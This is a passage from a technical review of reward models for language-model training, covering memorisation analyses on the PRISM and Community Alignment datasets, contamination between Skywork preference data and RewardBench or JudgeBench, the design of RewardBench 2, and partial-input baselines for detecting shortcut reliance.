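To find out what memorised pairs have in common, the researchers used standard language tools, existing classifiers and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano to annotate every response with 84 features. These cover 28 emotions, 23 kinds of dialogue act such as an apology or a command, 16 behaviours such as complying or adding a disclaimer, nine measures of length and complexity, four levels of politeness, three forms of sycophancy and one measure of how far the response presents its author as alive. For each pair, they used the difference in each feature between the chosen and the rejected response. They also included the datasets' information about users, conversations, response models and ratings.

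They then trained a small neural network, separate from the reward models, to predict each pair's TM, TG or CM from these features by regression. To see which features its predictions depended on, they computed Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among its contributors.

Suppose, for example, that the regression predicts a CM of 0.10 for an average pair. For one pair, knowing only the response models would raise the prediction to 0.20, knowing only the lengths would raise it to 0.14, and knowing both would raise it to 0.30. The response models add 0.10 if counted first and 0.16 if counted after length, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.13. Length adds 0.04 if counted first and 0.10 if counted second, so its Shapley value is 0.07. The two values sum to 0.20, the difference between the prediction for this pair and the average prediction.

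The researchers summed the values within each group of features and took the mean absolute size over all pairs:

| Dataset and group of features | TM | TG | CM | Variation in CM predicted by this group alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM: response model | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 2% |
| PRISM: user margin | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 21% |
| PRISM: length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 1% |
| PRISM: compliance and related behaviours | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0% |
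| PRISM: user traits | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 7% |
| Community Alignment: user margin (estimated) | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 24% |
| Community Alignment: user traits | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 19% |
| Community Alignment: emotions | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 8% |
| Community Alignment: length and complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0% |

Mean effects as large as 0.83 are hardly possible for a probability, so the researchers must have rescaled TM, TG and CM before the regression. The numbers are useful for comparing groups of features, but readers can learn little from them about the absolute size of the effects.

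A Shapley value describes the regression, so it describes the reward model only as far as the regression predicts the reward model's behaviour. The regression does not predict CM very well. All the features together predict 39% of the variation in CM on PRISM and about a third on Community Alignment, compared with 56% and 63% for TM. Some of the unexplained variation in CM is surely noise from having only five held-out runs, and some may come from features that nobody annotated, such as whether an answer is correct.

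### Response models in PRISM

In PRISM, the response model has the largest mean effect on TM, TG and CM. When a usually preferred response model loses a comparison, TM drops moderately and TG drops much further, so CM is high. The reward models seem to have learned which response models people tend to prefer and to have memorised the exceptions.

The reward models' ranking of the 21 response models is close to the participants'. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, is between 0.81 and 0.85, so the reward models and the participants put more than 90% of all pairs of response models in the same order. The reward models' rankings also change less than the participants' between chosen and rejected responses. The researchers ranked the response models once by their average score when chosen and once by their average score when rejected. The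 two rankings have a tau of 0.69 for the participants' scores and 0.80 for the reward models' scores.

One objection is that a response model's name stands for everything that distinguishes its responses, including their quality. The 84 features cover tone, length and behaviour, but not accuracy or usefulness. A reward model that scored good answers higher would also favour the better response models, and the regression would attribute this to the name. When one response model wrote both responses, TM in particular was much lower, as expected if the reward models had been using the response model's identity to rank responses. But nearly all such pairs come from later turns, where the two responses may be more alike and harder to rank.

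The ranking of features also depends on the measure used. On its own, the response model predicts only 2% of the variation in CM, while user margin predicts 21%. Calling the response model the "strongest predictor" is therefore accurate only for its contribution to the full regression. A group of features can have large Shapley values but little predictive power alone if its effect depends on other features, or if correlated features offset it.

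Fein and colleagues also found a bias towards the styles of particular language models among the five reward models they tested, so the PRISM result is not isolated.

### User margin

In both datasets, user margin is closely related to TM and less closely to TG. On PRISM, TM rises steadily as the gap between the participant's two ratings grows, while the effect on TG stays near zero except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation. In their view, an ideal reward model would use general rules to get clear cases right and memorise only close or controversial ones.

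On PRISM, the training method partly builds in the result. The researchers sorted the user margins into four groups and gave each group a value m of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, a method they took from the developers of Meta's Llama 2. The Llama 2 loss subtracts m from the score gap:

loss = −ln sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

At a score gap of 2, the loss is 0.127 for a pair with m = 0 and 0.313 for a pair with m = 1. Widening the gap further reduces the loss more than twice as fast for the second pair (0.27 compared with 0.12 per unit of score). Training therefore pushes harder on pairs with a large user margin, and TM rises with it. The paper's appendix prints a plus sign before the margin, which would reverse the effect, but the observed rise in TM fits a minus sign. The printed formula contains at least one misprint, because it subtracts the chosen response's score from itself.

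Community Alignment has no ratings, and its reward models were apparently trained without a margin term. The appendix reads "we do include a user margin", but it presents this as a difference from PRISM due to the lack of ratings, which makes sense only if a "not" is missing. If so, the loss cannot explain the relation between margin and TM in Community Alignment.

The Community Alignment margin has a different weakness. The researchers estimated it from how often users who answered the same prompt picked the same response. When users split, the training data contain identical text with opposite labels. Suppose 60% prefer response A to response B and 40% prefer B. Because a reward model's only input is the text, its loss is lowest when it gives A a probability of 0.6. The mean probability of the recorded preference is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, however long training lasts. TM therefore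 has to be low where people disagree, regardless of how the reward model allocates its memory. The paper also reports that pre-written opening prompts make up only about 2% of cases, so it is surprising that the estimate alone predicts 47% of the variation in TM.

It is debatable whether the pattern is a fault. A participant who rates two responses 62 and 60 might reverse them the next day. By Feldman's condition, memorising that choice helps only if the recorded label is probably right, and labels are least certain where the margin is smallest. A large margin records how strongly one person felt. In conversations about controversial topics, another participant may feel as strongly the other way, so a large margin does not necessarily mean that the case is obvious.

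More troublingly, reward models do little better on strong preferences than on weak ones when they have not trained on them. Yet user margin alone predicts 30% of the variation in TG on PRISM, nearly as much as the 36% it predicts for TM. Both findings could hold if large margins are common when a popular response model is compared with an unpopular one. The full regression would then attribute most of the effect to the response model.

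### Users from the second recruitment wave

User traits have the second-largest effect on CM in Community Alignment. Most of this comes from one group, people whose education ended with secondary school or earlier, who account for 22% of the preference pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. The clearest difference lay in when they joined:

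| Share of all users | Secondary school or less | Some post-secondary | Post-secondary graduate | Some or complete graduate degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 2% | 6% | 42% | 37% |
| Second wave | 13% | 1% | none listed | none listed |

Nearly nine in ten of the less-educated users came from the second wave, and more than nine in ten users in that wave were less educated. The researchers conclude that the reward models memorise a trait tied to how the users were recruited.

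The data cannot separate the effects of recruitment and education, because too few less-educated users came from the first wave and too few better-educated users came from the second. The table implies roughly 15 and eight, respectively, out of about 770 users. The cause could be education, income, experience with chat models, or anything else that differed between the waves, such as the date or the way recruiters found people.

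A second problem concerns the word "memorise". Less-educated users have lower TM and lower TG, and their CM is high because TG falls further. The reward models predict these users' choices less well even after training on them. When the researchers held out one less-educated user, most of the others stayed in the training data. A reward model that had learned a shortcut for the whole group could have applied it to the held-out user, which would have raised TG. The low TG suggests that what the reward models learned about these users did not carry over from one user to another. Their choices may be more varied, noisier, or too few to establish a pattern.

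The result is weak evidence that recruitment wave is a shortcut that raises the score, because a user trait alone cannot show which response someone chose. It is better evidence that average accuracy hides worse results for one group.

### Why length and compliance count as overgeneralised

The regression shows that the reward models rely on length most when they have not trained on the pair. On PRISM, length and complexity have a mean effect of 0.36 on TG and 0.15 on TM, and on Community Alignment 0.20 and 0.10. Verhoeven and colleagues call this reliance overgeneralisation, because the reward models apply a rule from the training data to new pairs whether or not it suits them. If the models had merely memorised that people chose the longer response in certain pairs, length would matter most for pairs in their training data.

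The reward models have learned to prefer longer responses and have memorised the exceptions. When the chosen response is longer, this rule already gives the right answer, so TG is high and training on the pair adds little. CM is high when the chosen response is shorter, because training has to correct the rule's wrong answer.

Compliance follows the same pattern. In PRISM, at least partly doing what the user asked, compared with not doing it, has a mean effect of 0.14 on TG and 0.05 on TM. CM was high when people chose a response that included a disclaimer or talked about itself instead of the request, so the reward models had to memorise that preference. Outright refusals show the same pattern, but only 1.65% of PRISM pairs and 0.01% of Community Alignment pairs (about 14) differ in whether a response refuses.

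The results on sycophancy are less uniform. When only the chosen response accepted the user's framing of a question without challenging it, TG fell in both datasets, so these reward models do not reward uncritical agreement by default. But on PRISM, they did better when only the chosen response validated the user's feelings.

The regression does not establish that the reward model overgeneralises from length, because a model that gave length the right weight would produce a similar pattern. Suppose people chose the longer response in 80% of otherwise equal pairs, and the reward model always gave the longer response a probability of 0.8. TG would be 0.8 where the longer response won and 0.2 where it lost, and training on the pairs where it lost would raise their CM. Yet this reward model would have the best possible loss on unseen pairs. Showing that the reliance on length is excessive requires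 comparing the reward model's preferences with what people choose when only length changes, as in the rewriting experiments.

The researchers also apply their criterion unevenly. User traits in Community Alignment also affect TG more than TM (0.50 compared with 0.28), but the researchers classify them as memorised. The response model in PRISM affects TG and TM about equally, and a learned rule with memorised exceptions describes its effect at least as well as the effect of length.

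### A check without hand-picked features

The annotated features cover only what the researchers thought to look for, so they also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's internal representation as a small number of active features. Its input was the difference between Llama-3.2-1B's representations of the chosen and rejected responses. The autoencoder had 32 features and used about four per pair. The researchers divided the memorisation map into four regions and also trained the network to predict which region a pair came from. GPT-5 then described each feature, and a smaller OpenAI model labelled a sample of pairs so that the researchers could check the description.

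On PRISM, pairs with high TM and high TG tended to have long, neutral chosen responses that did what the user asked. Pairs with high CM often had a brief chosen response, sometimes a single word. Pairs with middling TM and TG included political and other controversial topics. These patterns agree with the regression on length and compliance, and the method found them without starting from a list of suspected features.

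The agreement is encouraging, though the descriptions are rough. The description most associated with the high-CM region concerns brief and unelaborated responses, and its correlation with the feature it describes is 0.41. The one most associated with the middling region concerns factual background to a conflict, and its correlation is 0.22. The regions were hard to tell apart on Community Alignment, which the researchers attribute to the dataset's use of a single response model.

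### Testing on new groups

Based on these results, Verhoeven and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include data far from the training distribution, for example by holding out particular user groups or response models. They do not run such a test themselves. Their splits hold out individual people, but all 21 response models in PRISM and both recruitment waves in Community Alignment remain in the training data. TG therefore measures performance on new people whose groups and response models already appear in training. It does not estimate how much accuracy would fall if a whole group or response model were new.

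They cite the lower scores that reward models get on RewardBench 2 as recent support for the recommendation. However, the benchmark's developers filtered out prompts that resembled those in common training data. A fall in scores after that change is evidence about overlap between benchmark and training prompts, but it doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliar users and response models.

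## Overlap between training data and benchmark items

A reward model can also score well on a benchmark because its training data contain part of the benchmark, which researchers call contamination. How much contamination raises the score depends on which part of the benchmark is in the data.

An exact copy in the training data repeats a benchmark item's prompt, both responses and the label. A reward model that memorises the item will rank the responses correctly, regardless of what it has learned about quality.

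A near copy of a benchmark item has the same prompt, perhaps with small changes, but different responses. If the training data include the question about February 1900 with a chosen response that says 28 days, the reward model can learn the fact it needs for the benchmark item. When the prompt asks for a poem about February instead, a preference between two other poems helps little and may lead the model to prefer the wrong poem in the benchmark item.

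A shared template is wording that many benchmark items and training prompts have in common, such as an instruction to put the final answer in a box. The questions differ, so the training data don't contain the benchmark answers. But the template still works as a shortcut feature, because the reward model can learn what correct responses usually look like under that instruction, and this stops helping when the instruction changes.

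*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two language models, draws a similar distinction. It describes a language-model judge that checks training samples against benchmark questions for answer leakage, where solving the training problem yields the benchmark's answer, and method leakage, where the same method solves both problems and only the numbers or surface details differ. The judge classifies both as an unfair advantage.

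### N-gram matching

Developers usually search for overlap by looking for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. They typically ignore capitalization and punctuation, split every prompt into words, and list all the n-grams in the benchmark prompts and in the training prompts. They then flag any training prompt that shares at least one n-gram with the benchmark and delete it along with its responses.

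Suppose a benchmark prompt reads "Please explain in one short paragraph why 1900 was not a leap year", which is 13 words long:

| Training prompt | Longest shared run | Flagged at n = 7 | Flagged at n = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same prompt | 13 words | yes | yes |
| Please explain in one short paragraph why 1900 wasn't a leap year | 8 words | yes | no |
| Please explain in one short paragraph why the sky is blue | 7 words | yes | no |
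| Why did February 1900 have only 28 days? Keep it brief | 1 word | no | no |

At n = 7, the filter catches the light edit but also flags the question about the sky, which shares only a stock opening with the benchmark prompt. At n = 13, changing a single word prevents a copy from matching, because the prompt contains only one 13-gram. A prompt with fewer than n words can never match. Neither setting catches the paraphrase, which is the same question in different words.

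Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, points out that a language model can now easily paraphrase a prompt, and that matching can also miss multiple-choice questions with reordered or relabelled options. Reordering can defeat the filter only when the question itself has fewer than n words, because the n-word runs then include text from the options, and a new order can break them.

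### The Skywork preference data in 2024

In September 2024, Skywork released about 80,000 preference pairs, and reward models trained on them reached the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. That autumn, Lambert reported in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination* that many of the prompts overlapped with the benchmark.

The main source was Magpie Ultra, a dataset written by Llama 3.1 405B Instruct. The Magpie method gives a chat model only the formatting that comes before a user's message, and the model fills in a plausible request. Lambert wrote that he would never have expected such data to contain benchmark prompts. He suspected that Meta had trained the Llama model on some of them and that the model was reproducing them. Some of the prompts may have come from ordinary training sets, since part of RewardBench reuses prompts from Alpaca, a popular training set.

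The overlap was in the prompts. For each Magpie prompt, a model wrote five responses, and another reward model, ArmoRM, scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. The matches were at most near copies of RewardBench items, because their responses and labels did not come from RewardBench.

Lambert's script counts the n-grams of 7 to 13 words that prompts share, ignoring one-letter words such as "a". An unbroken shared passage of L words contains L − n + 1 n-grams of each length n, or 7L − 63 across all seven lengths. His three example matches have counts of 2,128, 350 and 294, exactly what shared passages of 313, 59 and 51 words would produce. Passages that long are almost certainly copies. One of them asks the model to play a version of "20 Questions" about the user's personality.

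His breakdown by subset, combined with the size of each subset, shows where the matches were:

| RewardBench subsets | Pairs | Matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM Math | 447 | 233 | 52% |
| Refusals (two subsets) | 200 | 63 | 32% |
| HumanEvalPack (six subsets) | 984 | 297 | 30% |
| AlpacaEval (three subsets) | 290 | 32 | 11% |
| MT Bench (three subsets) | 105 | 10 | 10% |
| LLMBar (five subsets) | 419 | 36 | 9% |
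| XSTest (two subsets) | 404 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Do Not Answer | 136 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 2,985 | 673 | 23% |

The number of distinct prompts may be lower than 673. The script searches six sources of the Skywork data separately, so it can count the same benchmark prompt up to six times. HumanEvalPack also poses the same programming problems in six languages. Between 44 and 53 prompts matched in each language, so these 297 matches may come from only about 50 problems.

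Skywork responded with a second version of the dataset. Skywork's model card says that version 0.2 removes 4,957 pairs, all from Magpie Ultra. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, ran the same script on both versions and on two other public preference datasets:

| Dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork version 0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
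| Skywork version 0.2 | 460 | 445 |
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |

Removing 92% of the flagged pairs reduced the number of matched benchmark prompts by only 32%, because the other sources still had matches of their own. Version 0.2 therefore still overlaps with the benchmark. The problem also affected many leaderboard models besides Skywork's, because developers had trained them on Preference 700K and Nectar.

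The counts also suggest that many matches were not copies. The 4,957 removed pairs matched at most 673 benchmark prompts, so each matched prompt had more than seven counterparts in the training data on average. Either the Llama model generated the same prompts repeatedly, or many of the pairs only shared a stock phrase of seven or more words with the benchmark.

### Why removal could raise scores

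If the overlap had inflated the Skywork models' scores, training without it should have lowered them. The average scores rose instead:

| RewardBench section | Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.1 | Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.2 | Gemma 2 27B, version 0.1 | Gemma 2 27B, version 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
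| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Average | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |

Liu and colleagues write that scores rose in every category except Chat, but this is true only of the smaller model. The larger model gained slightly on Chat and lost 1.5 points on Chat Hard. Both improved on Reasoning, which contains 530 of the 673 matches and so should have benefited most from contamination.

Their explanation is that many of the removed pairs had preference labels that conflict with RewardBench's. This is plausible because ArmoRM chose the labels. If ArmoRM scored a helpful answer to a dangerous request above a refusal, and RewardBench counts the refusal as correct, training on the near copy would teach the reward model the wrong choice for that item. However, they inspected the removed prompts and found no obvious differences from the rest, and they left a closer look at the responses for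 later.

The training procedure also changed. For version 0.2, the researchers held back a small validation set and stopped training early based on its results, whereas the paper describes the original training only as two passes through the data. Early stopping alone could raise the score. Random variation could also explain the gains, since they are only about half a point and the paper does not report repeated runs. The Chat section has 358 pairs, so a change of 1.1 points there equals four pairs.

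When the researchers also removed the remaining matches, the scores stayed almost the same. The results therefore show no sign that the overlap helped these models, although the other changes could have hidden a small benefit. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of random pairs, keep the stopping rule fixed and repeat the training several times. It would also report scores on matched and unmatched benchmark prompts separately, because contamination should help mainly on the matched ones.

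A benchmark can influence training even when the training data shares no text with it. After releasing their models, Liu and colleagues filtered the data further and raised the two RewardBench averages to 96.8 and 95.5. They did not release these newer models, partly because they could not tell whether the scores reflected better judgement or overfitting to the benchmark. A team that tries many ways of selecting data and keeps the one with the best RewardBench score gradually fits its reward model to that benchmark, and a search for shared n-grams would not detect this.

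### A needless instruction in JudgeBench

In July 2025, Skywork released a second series of reward models, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The team gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained eight models on 26 million of them. For one further version, labelled 40M, they also trained on discarded pairs, with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. This eight-billion-parameter model beat every earlier reward model they compared it with on all seven benchmarks, scoring 97.8% on RewardBench and 96.0% on RM-Bench.

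Wang found this hard to believe, particularly on JudgeBench. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes JudgeBench as 350 response pairs from GPT-4o and 270 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an emphasis on factual and logical correctness. The questions require knowledge and reasoning, yet a small model that computes one score without written reasoning was competitive with OpenAI's o3-mini, which can write thousands of words before it answers. Skywork had not released the new training data, so outsiders could not check it for overlap.

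Wang looked for indirect evidence instead. The prompts in JudgeBench's knowledge subset tell the model to repeat the letter of its answer five times, as in "KKKKK". The instruction makes answers easy to extract automatically but has no bearing on which answer is correct. He deleted the instruction from the 154 prompts and the repeated letters from the responses, then scored everything again. He says the responses still contain the answer once.

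| Skywork reward model | Original | After deletion | Drop in points | Share of lead over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 | 45% |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 | 19% |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.1 | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.2 | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 | 60% |

Comparing the first two models is most informative because they share a base model and differ mainly in the added pairs. The 40M model leads by six points on the original items but trails by three after the deletion. Wang concludes that it is substantially more overfitted to this template than the others and may have exploited the benchmark's public data.

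The last column in the table complicates this reading. A reward model at 80% can fall much further than one at 58% before reaching the 50% expected from random scoring. The two 2024 models lost a larger share of their lead over chance than the 40M model did. Their leads were small, so these shares are imprecise, but the ranking of the models depends on how one measures the drop.

A fall can also have causes other than overlap. The repeated letters tend to appear at the end of the text, where a reward model computes its score. This makes the final answer prominent, so a model with sound knowledge might use the letters and do worse without them. If a response has a lead-in to the repeated letter, deleting the letter also leaves a sentence unfinished. Neither explanation obviously accounts for the larger drop in the 40M model, but the test does not rule them out.

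With 154 items, each item is worth 0.65 points. The 40M model had a net loss of 21 items, and the others had net losses of seven to nine. The uncertainty depends on how many items changed in each direction, which Wang does not report. If no items went from wrong to right, the standard error of the 40M model's 13.6-point drop is 2.8 points. If ten did and 31 went from right to wrong, it is 4.0 points. In either case, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

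The difference between the first two models is less certain. The 40M model lost 14 more items than the other, or 9.1 points. Assuming the two drops are independent, the 95% interval is about 3 to 15 points if neither model gained any items, and about −1 to 19 if each gained ten. Small differences in procedure also affect the scores. Liu and colleagues report 76.6% for the ordinary V2 model on the same unaltered subset, three items more than Wang found.

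The Skywork team does not appear to have responded to the test directly, but its paper describes precautions against contamination. The researchers removed every training pair that shared a 13-gram with a benchmark's opening prompt. In a stricter check, they searched both prompts and responses for matches of 5 to 13 words and had a large Qwen language model judge whether the new matches were real. They report that none were.

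These checks make exact copies less likely but are weaker evidence against a shared template. The five-letter instruction begins with a 15-word sentence, so the first filter should have flagged any training prompt that repeated that sentence word for word. But the team treated about 23% of the flagged samples as false positives after inspecting them, and it had the Qwen model dismiss matches that were only common phrases. An instruction about answer format could easily count as a common phrase. Neither search would have caught a reworded version.

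### The construction of RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by using new prompts. Most came from people's conversations with chat models, which the researchers had obtained with consent and which nobody had released. They narrowed about 3,000 candidates to 1,865 prompts in six domains:

| Domain | Prompts | Source of prompts | What the correct response does better |
|---|---|---|---|
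| Factuality | 475 | unreleased human prompts | avoids factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | unreleased human prompts, with an added constraint | obeys a constraint such as avoiding the letter u |
| Math | 183 | unreleased human prompts | reaches the right answer |
| Safety | 450 | CoCoNot, an existing dataset | refuses or complies as appropriate |
| Focus | 495 | unreleased human prompts | answers the question asked |
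| Ties | 102 | written by the researchers | gives any of several right answers |

The unreleased human prompts make up 70% of the benchmark. Malik and colleagues compared their prompts with twenty widely used language model evaluations and made sure none overlapped. This check keeps the benchmark separate from the tests on which developers later measure the trained policy. The check did not cover preference datasets, so the benchmark relies on the prompts having been private to avoid overlap with a reward model's training data.

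The responses come from 20 models, except for some written by people. The researchers wanted a varied pool partly because they had found that reward models slightly favour the writing of the model they are built on. For the instruction-following items, they took all four responses to a prompt from the same model to reduce differences in general quality. For factuality, they asked some models to include subtle mistakes and kept an item only if GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed about which response was accurate. This removed about 30% of the items.

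Five of the six domains use best-of-4 accuracy. The sixth, Ties, has its own score, which also checks that the reward model does not strongly favour one right answer over another. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domains.

### What the 20-point gap measures

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The change of format, from choosing between two responses to choosing among four, could produce most of this gap even if the unseen prompts had no effect. If a reward model ranks 90% of pairs correctly and its comparisons with the three incorrect responses are independent, it picks the correct response in 0.9³ ≈ 73% of cases, which is 17 points lower with the same prompts and the same ability.

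But the comparisons are not independent. If the scores of correct and incorrect responses instead follow normal distributions with equal spread, 90% pairwise accuracy corresponds to 78% on best-of-4, a fall of 12 points. Switching from pairwise to best-of-4 therefore lowers a 90% accuracy by roughly 12 to 17 points.

Malik and colleagues trained reward models of their own and published scores on both benchmarks, which allows a rough comparison. The third column cubes the RewardBench score, as if that benchmark's average accuracy applied to three independent comparisons:

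| Base model and preference data | RewardBench | Cubed | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, Tülu data | 78.8% | 49% | 60.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B RL, Tülu and Skywork data | 83.7% | 59% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Tülu and Skywork data | 88.9% | 70% | 72.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, Skywork data | 87.1% | 66% | 65.8% |

Three of the four models score higher on RewardBench 2 than cubing predicts, and the fourth scores about as predicted. Unseen prompts are therefore not needed to explain the gap in these cases.

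RewardBench 2 changed the tasks as well as the prompts. Skywork's Gemma 2 27B model, trained on version 0.2 of the data, scores 94.3% on RewardBench and 75.3% on RewardBench 2. It scores only 37.5% on precise instruction following, which RewardBench did not test as a separate domain. Without that domain, its RewardBench 2 average would be 82.9%. It scores 91.7% on the Focus domain, which also uses unseen prompts, so new prompts alone do not make it fail.

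There is one hint that some models fit RewardBench too closely. The first and last rows of the table show the same base model trained with the same settings on different preference data. The Skywork data give an 8.3-point advantage on RewardBench. Cubing the scores would widen this to 17 points, but the advantage on RewardBench 2 is only 5.8. Malik and colleagues also found that the two benchmarks agree less closely for other developers' models than for their own, and they suggest that developers may have tuned their models to RewardBench. The mix of tasks could also explain the smaller advantage, because the Tülu data help more with factuality, which RewardBench did not test as a separate domain.

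The 20-point gap does not isolate the effect of unseen prompts. To measure that effect, researchers would have to keep the tasks, response models and scoring the same and vary only whether the prompts had appeared in training.

The best scores have also moved closer to 100%. The highest in Malik and colleagues' table was 84.1%, from a Skywork V2 model, and Skywork reports 86.5% for the 40M version. In mid-2026, Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, an unofficial collection of published results, listed a best score of 92.1% without naming the model. That figure needs confirmation, but if it is right, the distance from 100% has halved since the 84.1% score.

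### Disclosure, private tests and dated prompts

After the 2024 case, Lambert added a flag to the RewardBench leaderboard for models he knew had been trained on the affected dataset. He could do this because Skywork had published the data. Wang objects that such a flag encourages developers to hide their data, since nobody can flag a model whose training data are secret. He would instead label every model as open-source, open-weight or closed. The label would not detect overlap, but readers could see from it which scores outsiders can investigate.

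Benchmark designers can make overlap easier to avoid. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) presents MRMBench, a benchmark built partly from existing preference datasets, and describes a plan to release its training data so that others know what to leave out. For some datasets, MRMBench tests on the original validation splits, which developers usually exclude from training. This only works if developers do exclude them, and a team that gathers millions of pairs from dozens of public sources may include validation data without noticing.

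A private test set offers stronger protection, because nobody can train on items they have never seen. Wang recommends having some private benchmarks. However, outsiders can't inspect their items. Wang noticed the five-letter instruction only because JudgeBench is public, and a private benchmark with a similar quirk could keep rewarding a shortcut for years. Developers who submit many versions of a model and keep the best can also adapt to a private test through its scores alone.

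Another approach is to use prompts that are newer than the model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) builds on DeepSeek models from January 2025, so it leaves out RewardBench (March 2024) and JudgeBench (October 2024) but keeps RewardBench 2 (June 2025). This approach takes little effort and is easy to verify. However, the base model's release date does not rule out overlap with preference data that developers add later. The protection is also temporary, because RewardBench 2 is now public and the training data of a 2026 reward model could include it. A recent benchmark may also reuse old material, as RewardBench 2 does for its safety prompts.

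Even when a benchmark's prompts are new, its responses can come from a model that also generated training data. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct is one of the 20 models that generated responses for RewardBench 2, and it also generated both responses in 29,682 of the roughly 82,000 pairs in Skywork's 2024 dataset. A reward model trained on those pairs has learned that model's style before it is tested on any new prompts.

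## Tests that reveal reliance on shortcuts

A reward model trained on a benchmark's prompts, or on text from one of the models that generated the benchmark's responses, may still rank responses by their content. To find out what it ranks by, developers can hide part of the input, edit the input, search for features nobody has thought of, or relate the scores to labelled features. Some of these tests show only that the data contain a shortcut, and others are needed to show that a particular reward model uses it.

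### Partial-input baselines

A partial-input baseline is a predictor that receives only part of the input. If it picks the chosen response in a benchmark's pairs far more often than chance, a reward model could have scored well on those pairs without using the missing part.

The simplest baselines need no neural network. For length, the developer counts the words in both responses and always picks the longer one, or always the shorter one, depending on which won more often in the training pairs. For the models that wrote the responses, the developer works out how often each model won in one half of the pairs, then goes through the other half and picks the response from the model with the higher win rate.

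In RewardBench, the sources of the two responses determine the label in 937 of the 2,985 pairs. A predictor given only the source names could get all of these right and, by guessing at random on the rest, reach 66% accuracy overall. A reward model is not given the names, so it could reach this accuracy in the same way if it identified every source correctly from the text.

These baselines can miss a shortcut when developers pool different kinds of prompt. If the longer response is preferred 80% of the time in one half of a benchmark and 20% in the other, a single length rule scores 50% overall. A reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt could still reach 80% by favoring longer responses for one kind and shorter responses for the other, so developers have to fit the baseline to each subset separately.

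A stronger baseline uses the responses without the prompt. Training a new reward model on responses alone measures how well they predict the preference labels. Blanking the prompt for an existing reward model measures how much that model depends on the prompt, although a model that never saw an empty prompt in training may behave oddly when given one. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tested existing reward models on reasoning problems and reports that removing the problem statement changed the scores little, while altering the numbers in a solution changed them a lot.

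A reward model can score above chance without the prompt for legitimate reasons, since a garbled or self-contradictory response is often recognisable without the question, and a maths solution usually restates the problem. A better test gives each pair of responses two prompts that call for opposite rankings. For example, the responses could be "February had 28 days that year" and "February had 29 days that year", with the first correct for 1900 and the second for 2000. A predictor that doesn't see the prompt ranks the two responses the same way both times, so it scores exactly 50%. Any accuracy a reward model achieves above that must come from using the prompt.

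Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DARM*, trace neglect of the prompt to the training data. In some pairs, the quality of a response hardly depends on the prompt, and they argue that training on such pairs encourages the reward model to ignore it. Their remedy adds a term to the training objective that raises the conditional mutual information between prompt and score, given the response:

I(prompt; score | response) = H(score | response) − H(score | prompt, response)

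H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A reward model gives one fixed score to each prompt and response, so the last term is zero when scores are grouped into discrete levels. The remaining term measures how uncertain the score is to someone who knows only the response. Suppose the "28 days" response appears equally often with the 1900 and the 2000 prompt. The value is 0 bits for a reward model that gives the response the same score both times, and 1 bit for one that gives it a high score for 1900 and a low score for 2000.

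The paper reports more accurate and more consistent scoring than strong baselines, both in and out of distribution. But a high value alone proves little, because a reward model would also have one if its scores jumped whenever someone reworded the prompt, even though scores should depend on what the prompt asks and not on how it is phrased.

A baseline trained on partial input cannot show whether a given reward model relies on shortcuts. Srikanth and Rudinger make this point about natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, in the title of a 2022 paper: *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. An easy way to test the reward model itself is to compare its accuracy on pairs the baseline gets right with its accuracy on pairs the baseline gets wrong. An overall benchmark score combines these two accuracies.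 A large gap between them suggests that the reward model may rely on the same shortcuts as the baseline, though the pairs the baseline gets wrong may simply be harder.

### Edits that should leave the ranking alone

A developer can test the model directly by changing a part of the input that should not affect which response is better, scoring the pair again and counting how often the ranking stays the same. Wang ran a test of this kind by deleting a needless instruction from JudgeBench.

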